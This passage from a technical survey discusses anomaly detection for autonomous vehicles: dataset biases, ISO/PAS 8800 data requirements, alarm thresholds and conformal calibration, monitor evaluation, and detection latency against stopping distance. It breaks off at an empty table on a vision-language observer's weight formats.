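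*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 datasets and sorts them into three groups: real anomalies in real scenes, synthetic anomalies added to real scenes, and completely synthetic scenes.

Real anomalies have the right lighting, texture and sensor noise, but they are scarce. For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues recorded several hours of ordinary driving, but only two of their 70 anomaly sequences show objects they came across by chance on public roads, and they staged the other 68. Two spotters watched a quiet road for traffic while a third person placed objects on it, and the car drove past at no more than 50 km/h. This kind of staging leaves out the most dangerous situations, such as debris falling from a truck in dense motorway traffic.

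Pasting objects into real scenes is cheaper and gives exact labels. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which introduced the LIDO detector, does this for lidar by inserting computer models of objects into real scans, arranging their points to match the sensor's beams and adjusting the intensity of the returns. But *DriveOSS* notes that inserted objects cannot fully reproduce how real materials reflect laser light or how real objects block each other from the sensor's view.

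A simulator lets developers control everything in the scene, including events too dangerous to stage, but a detector that works on simulated images may still fail on real ones.

| Dataset | Anomalies | Size | Sensors | Known biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | Real | 2,104 images | Stereo camera | Small hazards around Stuttgart; coarse labels |
| RoadAnomaly21 (2021) | Real | 110 images | Various cameras | Web images, all in clear daylight; some anomalies are in the sky |
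| FS Static (2019) | Pasted | 1,030 images | Camera | Objects from 12 classes of ordinary photographs; clear daylight |
| StreetHazards (2019) | Simulated | 1,500 images | Simulated camera | Implausible sizes and places; mostly irrelevant to the vehicle's path |
| STU (2025) | Real | 9,982 scans | 8 cameras, 128-beam lidar | Mostly staged; clear daylight; scoring stops at 50 metres |
| nuScenes-OoD (2026) | Pasted | 6,019 scans | 32-beam lidar | Anomalies in 40% or 60% of scans, depending on the version |
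| DriveOSS (2026) | Real | 12,661 scans | 6 cameras, 128-beam lidar | Normal training data include one drive each at night, in rain and in snow |

The frequency of anomalies in nuScenes-OoD is useful for comparing detectors but is a poor guide to what share of alarms will be correct on the road. Suppose a detector flags 95% of scans with an anomaly and 5% of those without. If 40% of scans contain an anomaly, about 93% of its alarms are correct, but if only one scan in 10,000 does, about one alarm in 530 is correct.

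The datasets also differ in what counts as normal. In most of the surveyed datasets, an object is anomalous if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. Others remove a known class from the training images and treat it as unknown. Vistas-NP, the largest dataset in the survey with 11,167 images, does this with people. A detector can score well on Vistas-NP by flagging pedestrians, whom a real driving system must recognize. Bogdoll and colleagues warn that developers cannot simply combine most of the datasets because their labelling rules differ.

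Real recordings seem the better choice for a final test, even though there are few of them. Pasted and simulated anomalies are better suited to training and to finding weaknesses, because developers can create thousands of variations and an unnoticed difference from reality does less harm in those uses.

### What a detector learns from stand-ins

Mu and colleagues object that pasted objects teach a detector to look for unusual textures. The same problem arises with any trait that separates these stand-ins for real anomalies from normal images, such as sharper edges, different lighting or a different resolution. A detector that relies on these traits would do well on other pasted objects but could miss a real roll of carpet, which has none of them.

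The Fishyscapes benchmark, which includes FS Static, has two checks for detectors that react to pasting rather than to unknown objects. The first alters the Cityscapes background images too, so a detector gains nothing by looking for altered pixels. The second pastes in objects from known classes, such as cars, so a detector that flags a pasted car as unknown is reacting to the pasting.

Newer methods generate synthetic anomalies. Hodge and colleagues describe FodFoM, which uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble the training classes but differ from them, and blurs the known objects in normal images to create examples of background alone. Generated images may avoid the cut edges of pasted objects, but they can have regularities of their own, so checks like those in Fishyscapes remain necessary.

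Stand-ins can also cover too few kinds of object. Some detectors learn about unknown objects from the unlabelled regions of ordinary training images. Nekrasov and colleagues cite evaluations in which two such methods, OSIS and EOPSN, performed poorly on anomalies. They attribute this to the methods needing unknown objects to appear in those regions during training. The evidence is indirect because these methods also differ from their competitors in design.

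To measure directly how much detection depends on having seen something similar, developers could train two detectors of the same design, one on stand-ins from five categories of object and the other on stand-ins from all six, then compare them on real objects of the sixth. They would repeat this for each category. *DriveOSS* would suit such a test because it sorts its anomalies into six categories, including furniture, tools and packaging. Without a result of this kind, a high score for a detector trained on stand-ins is weak evidence that it will detect kinds of object nobody thought of.

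### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of data

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI that performs a vehicle function or serves as a safety mechanism, so it applies to a learned anomaly detector with safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification covers supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, which includes detectors that learn without labels.

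Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires a life cycle for datasets, with stages for safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Hawkins (2025) lists the main obligations in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by the British standards body BSI. Developers must look for gaps in the data that could violate a safety requirement, identify their causes and specify countermeasures. They must also link the data requirements to the AI system's safety requirements. ISO explains that applications vary too much for detailed requirements on process or product, so each project has to argue that its own data are sufficient.

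Hawkins applies this to a network that detects stop signs for a vehicle on UK roads. The network must correctly detect a sign on the vehicle's planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. Hawkins derives five example requirements for the data from four criteria:

- Relevance: the images must be representative of those from the vehicle's camera, and they must show only signs found on UK roads.
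- Accuracy: each labelled box must contain the entire sign, even if something partly hides it.
- Balance: every sign in the UK regulations must have the same number of samples.
- Completeness: the samples must represent every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

The developers start with about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all from German roads. They remove signs that do not exist in the UK, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed limit signs. They create artificial rain, fog and glare to fill gaps in the data. They set aside 20% of each class for internal tests. People outside the development team assemble separate verification data, which include difficult combinations of conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

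The example shows how hard the requirements are to meet. The balance requirement also covers UK signs that Germany lacks, and removing German signs from the data does not add these. Hawkins gives three or four levels for each of the six conditions, which makes 1,728 combinations if all are viable. Spread evenly, 52,000 images would provide about 30 per combination, and less than one per combination for each class of sign.

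Most of these requirements could also apply to the normal driving data for an anomaly detector. Completeness would be especially important, because a missing combination of ordinary conditions can cause false alarms. The balance requirement has no direct equivalent for anomalies, since nobody can list every unknown kind and collect the same number of each.

### Mining fleet logs for rare events

A fleet of vehicles meets far more rare events than a research team can stage, but it records more data than people can label. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution as a "data flywheel". Software flags probable errors, annotators correct the labels, and developers retrain the network and send it back to the vehicles. According to the paper, Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. Waymo uses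 a "critic" model to find poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles and feeds these cases into a simulator.

Other searches rely on conflicts between sources. To build CODA-ONCE, one part of CODA, the developers found groups of lidar points that belonged to no known object and projected them into the camera image. They kept the groups that an object detector could not classify. People then removed false positives and added objects the search had missed.

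When software searches fleet data for anomalies, it misses those it doesn't recognize. Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 mattresses and 1,000 sheets of transparent plastic, and its detector flags 90% of the mattresses and 1% of the sheets. The log then contains 900 mattresses and 10 sheets. Retraining on this log will improve the detector mainly on mattresses, and testing on logged cases will make it look almost perfect. Nekrasov and colleagues observed that their baseline models tended to label anomalies as normal with high confidence, so a search for low-confidence predictions would have missed many of them.

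Developers can reduce this bias by saving recordings for reasons unrelated to the anomaly score, such as hard braking, a collision or a human intervention. The share of these events that the detector also flagged gives a rough check on what it misses. This check does not cover objects that caused no reaction. A random sample of all driving could include them, but it would have to be very large. If an event appears in one frame out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 frames will usually contain none.

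### New sensors, cities and seasons

Even good normal data go out of date. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several kinds of distribution shift, a change between the data used for development and those met in operation. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the correct label for a given input, described by p(y|x), does not. For example, a camera network trained in daylight receives different pixels at night, although the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Heavier rain than expected has a similar effect. In a label shift, the mix of classes p(y) changes, for example when a new type of vehicle becomes common. Moving a car from the United States to the UK can change the vehicles, the weather and the road layout together.

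A small shift in the scores of normal frames can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose these scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 3. About 0.13% of normal frames then raise an alarm. If winter raises the mean to 1, the share becomes 2.3%, about 17 times as high, although the streets are no more dangerous. A shift in the other direction would silently reduce the number of anomalies caught.

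Perception itself can also get worse when conditions differ from the training data. In *DriveOSS*, the overlap between predicted and true regions of known classes fell from 58.35% on the normal validation drives, which resembled the training data, to 40.99% on the test drives for LIDO, the best model tested. Adding cameras to another lidar model raised its score by 13.46 points on the validation drives but lowered it by 2.65 points on the test drives.

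Developers therefore need normal recordings from the new sensor, city or season before they rely on the old threshold. Nekrasov and colleagues took a small step in this direction for STU by adding ordinary driving recorded with their own 128-beam sensor to training data that came mainly from a 64-beam lidar. A production team would also need new calibration and test data, since retraining changes the scores. An August 2024 draft of the ISO specification lists field data collection and the retraining, revalidation and renewed approval of AI systems among its topics.

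Automatic updates can also make a detector even less likely to flag the anomalies it has missed. If a fleet adds every recording without an alarm to its normal driving data, those anomalies go in as well, and the next version learns to treat them as normal. Before the fleet adds recent driving to this data, people or an independent detector should check a sample of it for missed anomalies.

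## Setting the alarm threshold

An FPR95 of 5% would be a respectable result on most of the benchmarks described earlier. But if a detector with that rate scores whole frames from a camera that records 10 frames a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames, nearly all of them normal, and the detector flags about 1,800 of the normal ones, or one every two seconds. A vehicle that braked for each of them would be unusable. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more anomalies.

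### Waiting for several frames

A persistence filter raises an alarm only when several consecutive frames exceed the threshold. Suppose it requires five. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance that all five frames in a given run of normal frames would be wrongly flagged would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. An hour contains about 36,000 overlapping runs of five frames, so the filter would raise about 0.011 false alarms an hour, or one every 89 hours.

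The filter also makes the detector less sensitive. If an anomaly is visible for five frames, the chance of flagging all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, compared with 95% for a single frame. If it stays in view for ten frames, the chance of flagging five in a row rises to about 97%. The alarm cannot come before the fifth frame, and this delay uses up time the vehicle may need for braking. The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a similar one-second delay on hard braking, meant to limit reactions to false alarms.

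In practice, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a wet patch of road that raises a false alarm in one will probably do so in the next. Suppose the detector still flags 5% of normal frames, but each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The flagged frames then form about 180 episodes an hour, averaging ten frames each. About 66% of these episodes last at least five frames, so the filter lets through about 118 false alarms an hour. It removes about a third of the episodes, whereas it would remove nearly all of them if frames were independent.

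Misses are also correlated across frames. A detector that does not respond to a sheet of transparent plastic in one frame will probably miss it in the next, however many frames the filter uses. Developers cannot calculate the number of alarm episodes or missed objects from the single-frame error rate, so they need to count both in continuous recordings.

Averaging scores over time is a gentler filter. Mao and colleagues average their reconstruction error over 100 frames, which would be ten seconds at the frame rate used here. This suits a lasting change such as darkness, but it would dilute the score of a carpet in view for two seconds. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, uses a window of 50 samples and gives the most recent ones the most weight.

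### How rarity affects the share of true alarms

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged frame really contains an anomaly:

P(anomaly | alarm) = d·r / [d·r + f·(1 − r)]

Here r is the share of frames that contain an anomaly, d is the share of those frames that the detector flags, and f is the share of normal frames that it flags. With d = 95%, f = 5% and one anomalous frame in 10,000, the rule gives the earlier result of one correct alarm in about 530. For half of the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or between three and four flagged normal frames an hour, while d stayed at 95%.

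The same reasoning applies to whole events. Suppose a vehicle meets a real anomaly once in 100 hours and the filtered detector catches 97% of these anomalies. With one false alarm every 89 hours, about 46% of alarms would be true. With 118 false alarms an hour, only about one alarm in 12,000 would be true, so a remote operator would have little reason to take any of them seriously.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

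Even a small share of true alarms can be acceptable if false alarms are cheap and misses are expensive. Let p be the probability that there is a real hazard, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. An alarm is worth raising when the expected cost of staying silent, p·C_miss, exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p)·C_false. This gives the threshold

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

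*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) proposes this rule for choosing which detections an ordinary object detector keeps. If a user would accept λ false alarms to avoid one missed object, the detector keeps a detection when its probability p of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 99, it keeps everything that has at least a 1% chance of being real.

The harms to be weighed in setting a threshold, from a blocked road to wasted operator time, are hard to quantify because they depend on the situation. Braking hard on an empty street does little harm, but braking hard with a lorry close behind may be more dangerous than driving over a plastic bag. A single threshold for all situations is therefore likely to be wrong in many of them.

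The probability p also has to reflect how rare anomalies are on the road. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on data in which 40% of scans contain an anomaly, as in one version of nuScenes-OoD, and a certain score corresponds to a 90% probability of an anomaly. On a road where one scan in 10,000 contains an anomaly, the same score corresponds to a probability of only about 0.13%. If developers didn't correct for this difference, the vehicle would brake far too often.

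Each response can have its own threshold because each causes and prevents different losses. Suppose that hitting an unexpected object causes a loss of 1,000 units, that slowing down causes a loss of 1 unit and prevents 30% of the collision loss, and that hard braking causes a loss of 50 units and prevents 95%. If p is the probability of a collision when the vehicle does nothing, the expected loss is 1,000p for doing nothing, 700p + 1 for slowing down and 50p + 50 for hard braking. Slowing down has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.33% and 7.5%, and hard braking does when p is higher. Below both thresholds, the vehicle can save the recording for its developers. Slowing down early also gives the detector more frames before the vehicle must decide whether to brake hard. However, Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors cover only flagging a problem, not what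 the system should do next.

### Correcting confidence when something is unusual

Cost-based thresholds only work if the probabilities are accurate, and a network's confidence tends to be least accurate when its input is unusual. Mao and colleagues use anomaly scores to correct this confidence instead of triggering an alarm. On their model car, a small network uses a single image to estimate the probability that the car will still be within a safe distance of its intended line up to 50 steps later. The correction does not change this network.

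First, the software averages the network's answers for the original image and eight copies with slightly altered contrast, colour and noise. It then applies temperature scaling, which converts the averaged probability p into its logit, ln[p/(1 − p)], divides this by a temperature T and converts the result back into a probability. The anomaly scores set the temperature:

T = T_k · exp(w_ρ·ρ + w_δ·δ)

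T_k is a base value for predictions k steps ahead, ρ is the camera-based reconstruction score, and δ is the score for steering and motion. The weights w_ρ and w_δ come from training. As the scores rise, T rises and the probability moves towards 50%. For example, a confidence of 95% becomes about 81% at T = 2 and 68% at T = 4.

The team fitted the weights on normal driving and on artificial disturbances, such as fog, frost and steering commands shifted in time. They then tested the correction on 22,253 frames from the real car under the four disturbances described earlier, including darkness and processing delays, none of which were in the training data. Their main measure was the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with how often its predictions came true, and averages the gaps.

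This error averaged 0.274 without correction, 0.218 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.184 with the best competing method. The new method reduced it to 0.116, 37% below that competitor. Averaging over altered images alone gave 0.162, and adding the camera-based score accounted for the rest of the improvement.

An error of 0.116 means that stated confidence was still off by nearly 12 percentage points on average, which is too coarse for thresholds such as 0.33% or 7.5%. The temperature also cannot move a prediction across 50%, so it makes no difference to a vehicle that acts only at that point. It can matter for a vehicle that, for example, slows down when its confidence in staying safe falls below 90%. The experiment did not test whether the car would leave the track less often if it acted on the corrected confidence, which Mao and colleagues leave to future work. The experiment also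 did not include unknown objects on the track.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold without needing an accurate probability. In the version that *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* applies to robots, developers need only recordings of normal runs not used for training. They smooth the scores within each run and record each run's highest smoothed score. With n runs and a permitted false alarm rate of α, the standard procedure is to sort these values from lowest to highest and set the threshold to the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. For 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th value.

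The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally probable. The highest score of a new normal run is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the 95th-smallest old value only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

This guarantee holds for any detector, even one that produces random scores, because it doesn't cover missed anomalies. It applies to whole runs and to the average over all conditions. If each run is an hour of driving, up to one hour in 20 may contain false alarms, and most of those hours could be rainy. A limit of one run in 1,000 would require at least 999 normal runs for calibration.

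Conformal risk control uses the same idea to limit misses. Taylor and colleagues apply it to their object detector with a budget α for the average share of objects missed. They choose the highest confidence threshold τ that satisfies

[n / (n + 1)] · R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share of objects that the detector misses in n calibration images. With a budget of 20%, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the share between 18.8% and 19.4%, at a cost of 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibration for night conditions brought the misses back within the budget, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A guarantee on one kind of error can therefore be useless if nobody limits the other kind.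 The vehicle also has to know which conditions it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that the team tried did not reliably identify fog.

The night result shows that the guarantee no longer holds when driving conditions differ from the calibration data. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, point out that time-series data also violate exchangeability, which is a reason to calibrate on whole runs instead of frames. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists sensor changes as another cause and cites a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration samples per class, which would be hard to meet for rare objects.

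Performance can hold up even after a guarantee has lapsed. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a method for predicting road users' movements was calibrated on low-speed driving and kept its intended coverage on high-speed driving. The paper also reports coverage of about 90% in five pedestrian scenes that were absent from training, but the calibration data came from those same scenes, so this is weaker evidence that an old calibration still works in a new place. After a shift, developers have to measure performance again to know whether it has held up.

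Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the calibration during operation:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

The target error rate is δ, and δ_t is the rate currently used to set the range of predicted values. The error e_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the last range and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast δ_t adjusts. After an error, δ_t falls and the next range becomes wider. Over T steps, the average error rate differs from the target by at most [max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ] / (Tγ), whatever the conditions. If δ and δ₁ are 5% and γ is 0.01, this limit is about 0.27 percentage points over an hour (36,000 frames). Over an encounter of 100 frames, it is 96 percentage points, so almost any error rate would satisfy it.

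The method also needs to learn the true value soon after each prediction. A vehicle can do this when it predicts where another car will be, but not when it ignores an object, because nobody tells it whether that object was an anomaly. Lin and colleagues use the method to predict collisions directly, so an unfamiliar input causes no alarm unless it could lead to a safety violation. In tests with small racing cars and race cars among moving obstacles, they combined the method with predictors that adapt to new conditions, and the monitor caught most violations with fewer false alarms than adaptive conformal prediction alone. However, they assume that the monitor knows every obstacle's position without error, so it could not warn of a carpet that perception had labelled as road.

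### Judging the effect on the whole system

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that compare a system with and without its monitor. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the loss in the system's ability to do its job. In the simplest version, developers count images. If the perception network is wrong about an image, that image adds to the safety gain when the monitor rejects the network's output and to the residual hazard when the monitor accepts it. If the network is right and the monitor rejects its output, the image adds to the availability cost.

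*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to a network that locates runways for landing aircraft. The paper tests three monitors on 2,212 images. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude, another checks the brightness and other general properties of the image, and the third checks the network's internal values.

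| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. Only about 22% of the rejections by the position monitor or the image monitor were for real errors, compared with 20.2% for random rejection and 38% for the monitor of internal values. In heavy artificial fog, the image monitor caught nearly all errors but rejected 94% of the correctly handled images. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

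Counting images can still make a monitor look better than it is, because it leaves out what the vehicle does after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that meets a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and lost pixels. The monitor checked image contrast and looked for implausible jumps in the detected objects, and any alarm stopped the car. Measured per image, the monitor performed well, with a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. The team then measured accidents and driving time instead. Accidents occurred in 15% of the runs without the monitor, and the monitor prevented only half of them while reducing availability by 80%.

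The main reason is that one early false alarm was enough to keep the car stationary for the rest of a run, and an availability cost of 6.5% corresponds to about 14 images in a run of 220. A real vehicle could drive on after a check, so the 80% loss partly reflects the rules of the simulation. But the simulated car also stopped instantly, which made the monitor look safer than it would be on a road.

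A false alarm can also make a system less safe. In another of the team's tests, a monitor for drones in an emergency sometimes rejected a safe landing zone when no other was available. Such errors can make the safety gain negative. A needless stop in front of a lorry on a motorway could have the same effect, but the car simulation could not measure this because it counted only collisions with the pedestrian.

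## How fast a detector must be

An alarm about the roll of carpet helps only while the vehicle can still brake or steer around it. The longest acceptable delay depends on the vehicle's speed, the road surface and the distance at which the detector recognises the object. The actual delay has several parts, and the detector's computation is often not the largest.

### From the camera to the brakes

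Suppose a camera records ten frames a second, and the carpet comes into view just after an exposure ends. The durations below are invented but plausible.

| Step | What happens | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The camera begins its next exposure | up to 100 |
| Exposure and readout | The sensor collects light and passes on the pixel values | 30 |
| Transfer | The image reaches the computer's memory | 10 |
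| Inference | The network computes the anomaly score | 50 |
| Filtering | Four more frames confirm the alarm | 400 |
| Decision | The planner selects a response | 50 |
| Actuation | The brakes build up pressure | 150 |

The total is 790 ms, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 11 metres in that time. Halving the inference time would shorten this distance by 35 centimetres. Requiring three frames instead of five would shorten it by 2.8 metres but cause more false alarms.

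A detector can have a high frame rate and still have a long delay. If each image passes through three processors in turn and each processor takes 33 ms, the system completes 30 images a second, but every result is about 100 ms old.

The detector may also have to share a processor with the perception network. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) assumes that a vehicle must classify each image within 33 ms. YOLOv5, an object detector released that year, needed 25.5 ms, which left 7.5 ms for any protective measure. A monitor that reuses the network's internal values might fit into this time, but an ensemble of five YOLOv5 networks, run in sequence, would take about 128 ms.

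### The fault tolerant time interval

For faults, ISO 26262 provides a way to set the deadline. As Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, explain, the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) is the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. It assumes that no safety mechanism acts in the meantime. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out how engineers divide the time available:

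detection time + reaction time = fault handling time < FTTI

Detection includes confirming the fault, and reaction lasts until the system reaches a safe state. Suppose a radar fails, its self-test runs every 50 ms, and the monitor reports a fault after three failed tests. Detection takes up to 150 ms. If switching to a second radar takes another 100 ms, the fault handling time is up to 250 ms, which is within an FTTI of 400 ms but not one of 200 ms. The same deadline applies when a vehicle must continue driving after a fault. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires the whole switch from the normal system to the fallback to finish within the FTTI.

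Software that runs only when a message arrives will not detect a missing one. In an emergency-braking example, *Maxwait* (2026) uses a timer to start a check whether or not the lidar and radar data have arrived, so the software can detect a missing input within a fixed time.

Fast detection is of little use if the vehicle reacts slowly. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies the same intervals to attacks on a vehicle's software. Starting replacement software, which is only one part of the reaction, took up to 1,710 ms. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels almost 24 metres in that time. Spreading a function across many computers also adds delay. A central computer can reduce this delay, but its failure can disable everything that runs on it.

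*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 calls for dividing the FTTI but gives very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues add that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers still have to choose a threshold for the score, but the choice is explicit. They then introduce a fault in a test and measure how long the score takes to pass the threshold. The shortest such time becomes the FTTI.

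The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) suits a failed radar better than a carpet the network can't recognise, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes a system's nominal performance. The network has been unable to recognise the carpet since the developers released the software, so an interval starting then would already have lasted months. It makes more sense to start the interval when the carpet comes into view, but the time available then varies with each encounter.

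### Stopping distance and the longest permissible delay

For an obstacle in the lane, the deadline follows from the stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance travelled during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. The table assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Planned stops are gentler and take longer.

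| Delay | 50 km/h: before braking | 50 km/h: total | 110 km/h: before braking | 110 km/h: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | 0.2 m | 12.3 m | 0.5 m | 58.8 m |
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 13.4 m | 3.1 m | 61.4 m |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 19.0 m | 15.3 m | 73.6 m |

If the carpet comes into view 15 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, the vehicle stops in time with a delay of 100 ms. With a delay of 500 ms, it has 8 metres left for braking and hits the carpet at about 29 km/h.

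To find the longest permissible delay, set the stopping distance equal to the sight distance s and solve for t:

t_max = s/v − v/(2a)

At 50 km/h, this gives a limit of 1.29 seconds for a sight distance of 30 metres and 0.21 seconds for 15 metres. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit for 30 metres falls to 0.42 seconds. At 110 km/h on a dry road, the limit is 1.36 seconds for 100 metres and 0.05 seconds for 60 metres.

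A vehicle travelling at 110 km/h cannot stop within 50 metres, however fast its detector is. The STU benchmark scores lidar points only up to that distance, so even a perfect score would not show that a vehicle could stop for debris at motorway speed.

The relevant sight distance is where the detector recognises an object, which can be much closer than where the object becomes visible. A slower detector can therefore be the better choice if it recognises objects from farther away. At 110 km/h, a vehicle travels about 3 metres during an extra 100 ms of computation. If the detector uses that time to process a sharper image and so recognises a carpet at 90 metres instead of 80, the vehicle has about 7 metres more in which to respond.

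### Why the slowest result matters

A detector that usually takes 50 ms might take 500 ms on one frame in a thousand. Its average time would still be about 50 ms, but at ten frames a second it would produce 36 late results an hour. A vehicle that needs an answer within 100 ms could miss its deadline on any of those frames.

Engineers therefore try to find the worst-case execution time, the longest time a program can take on a given processor for any permitted input. Measurements show only the longest time during testing. Engineers can find an upper limit by analyzing the program and the processor, but this is difficult for graphics processors, on which many calculations compete for the same memory.

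Late results have several common causes. A detector that shares a processor may have to wait for another program to finish. A processor that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to cool down, and a drop of one third can lengthen a 50 ms calculation to 75 ms. Programs on separate processors can also delay each other if they move large amounts of data through the same memory. These causes can coincide at a crowded junction on a hot day, when the software has more road users to track and more data to move, and the processor is hotter. A late alarm could also do most harm in these conditions.

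Average times can hide this variation even in a small system. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) timed a drone's software on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles. Detecting objects and encoding their descriptions took 53 ms on average, and planning took 23 ms. Run in sequence, these steps average 76 ms, well within the 100 ms available at ten cycles a second. But the planning time had a standard deviation of 19 ms, so a plan that took two standard deviations longer than average would bring the total to 114 ms.

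Delays also affect prediction quality. Mao and colleagues tested their model car with variable delays and frozen camera images. They list competition for the processor, overheating and stalled sensor readout as real causes of such faults. The AUROC of the car's safety predictor averaged 0.944 in normal driving and 0.756 with these faults. A frozen image can look normal, so a detector that examines single images may miss it. Comparing the image's timestamp with the current time is a simpler check.

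Developers can reduce late results by reserving processor time for the detector or limiting its work in each cycle. A watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm when no result arrives in time, detects those that are still late. If the vehicle braked after every late result, the 36 late frames an hour in the earlier example would cause 36 false alarms. The software could instead use the previous score for a short, fixed period before it treats the detector as failed.

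### Measured times

Published detection times can be compared only when the hardware and the task are known. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a vision-language model once or twice a second alongside the normal driving software. Such a model takes images and text as input and answers in text. When it detects an anomaly, it would hand control to a separate fail-safe system.

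| Component | Source | Hardware and conditions | Time | Travel at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety predictor | Mao and colleagues | Processor not stated; nine versions of one small image | about 15 ms | 0.2 m |
| Reconstruction score | Mao and colleagues | Processor not stated; 100 frames | 52.4 ms | 0.7 m |
| Full calibration | Mao and colleagues | Processor not stated; calculated from scratch | 524.7 ms | 7.3 m |
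| Fast anomaly detector | Sinha and colleagues | Jetson AGX Orin | 53 ms | 0.7 m |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step answer | Sinha and colleagues | Remote server | 3.10 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4, step-by-step answer | Sinha and colleagues | Remote server | 18.88 s | 262 m |
| Vision-language observer | Runwal and colleagues | Desktop RTX 5090; five video frames | 485 ms | 6.7 m |

Repeatedly running a model of the car's motion with Monte Carlo dropout took more than half of the 524.7 ms in the calibration study. Mao and colleagues suggest updating the anomaly scores only every ten frames while running the safety predictor on every frame. They calculate that this reduces the average scoring time to about 33 ms per frame. But each score still takes about a third of a second to compute and, at ten frames a second, stays in use for a second. It can therefore be 1.3 seconds old, and a car at 50 km/h travels 18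 or 19 metres in that time.

The vision-language observer takes about half a second per frame, some 50 times faster than an unoptimised version of the same model, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which took about 25 seconds on the same graphics card. Runwal and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more efficient attention calculation and to quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. They do not report a separate accuracy result for NVFP4, the 4-bit format they credit. In their own comparison, a 16-bit version without quantization took only 485 ms, so quantization was not necessary for this speed.

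In that comparison, the model judged clips made for practising the hazard perception part of the UK driving test.

| Weight format | Time | Hazards caught | Normal cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
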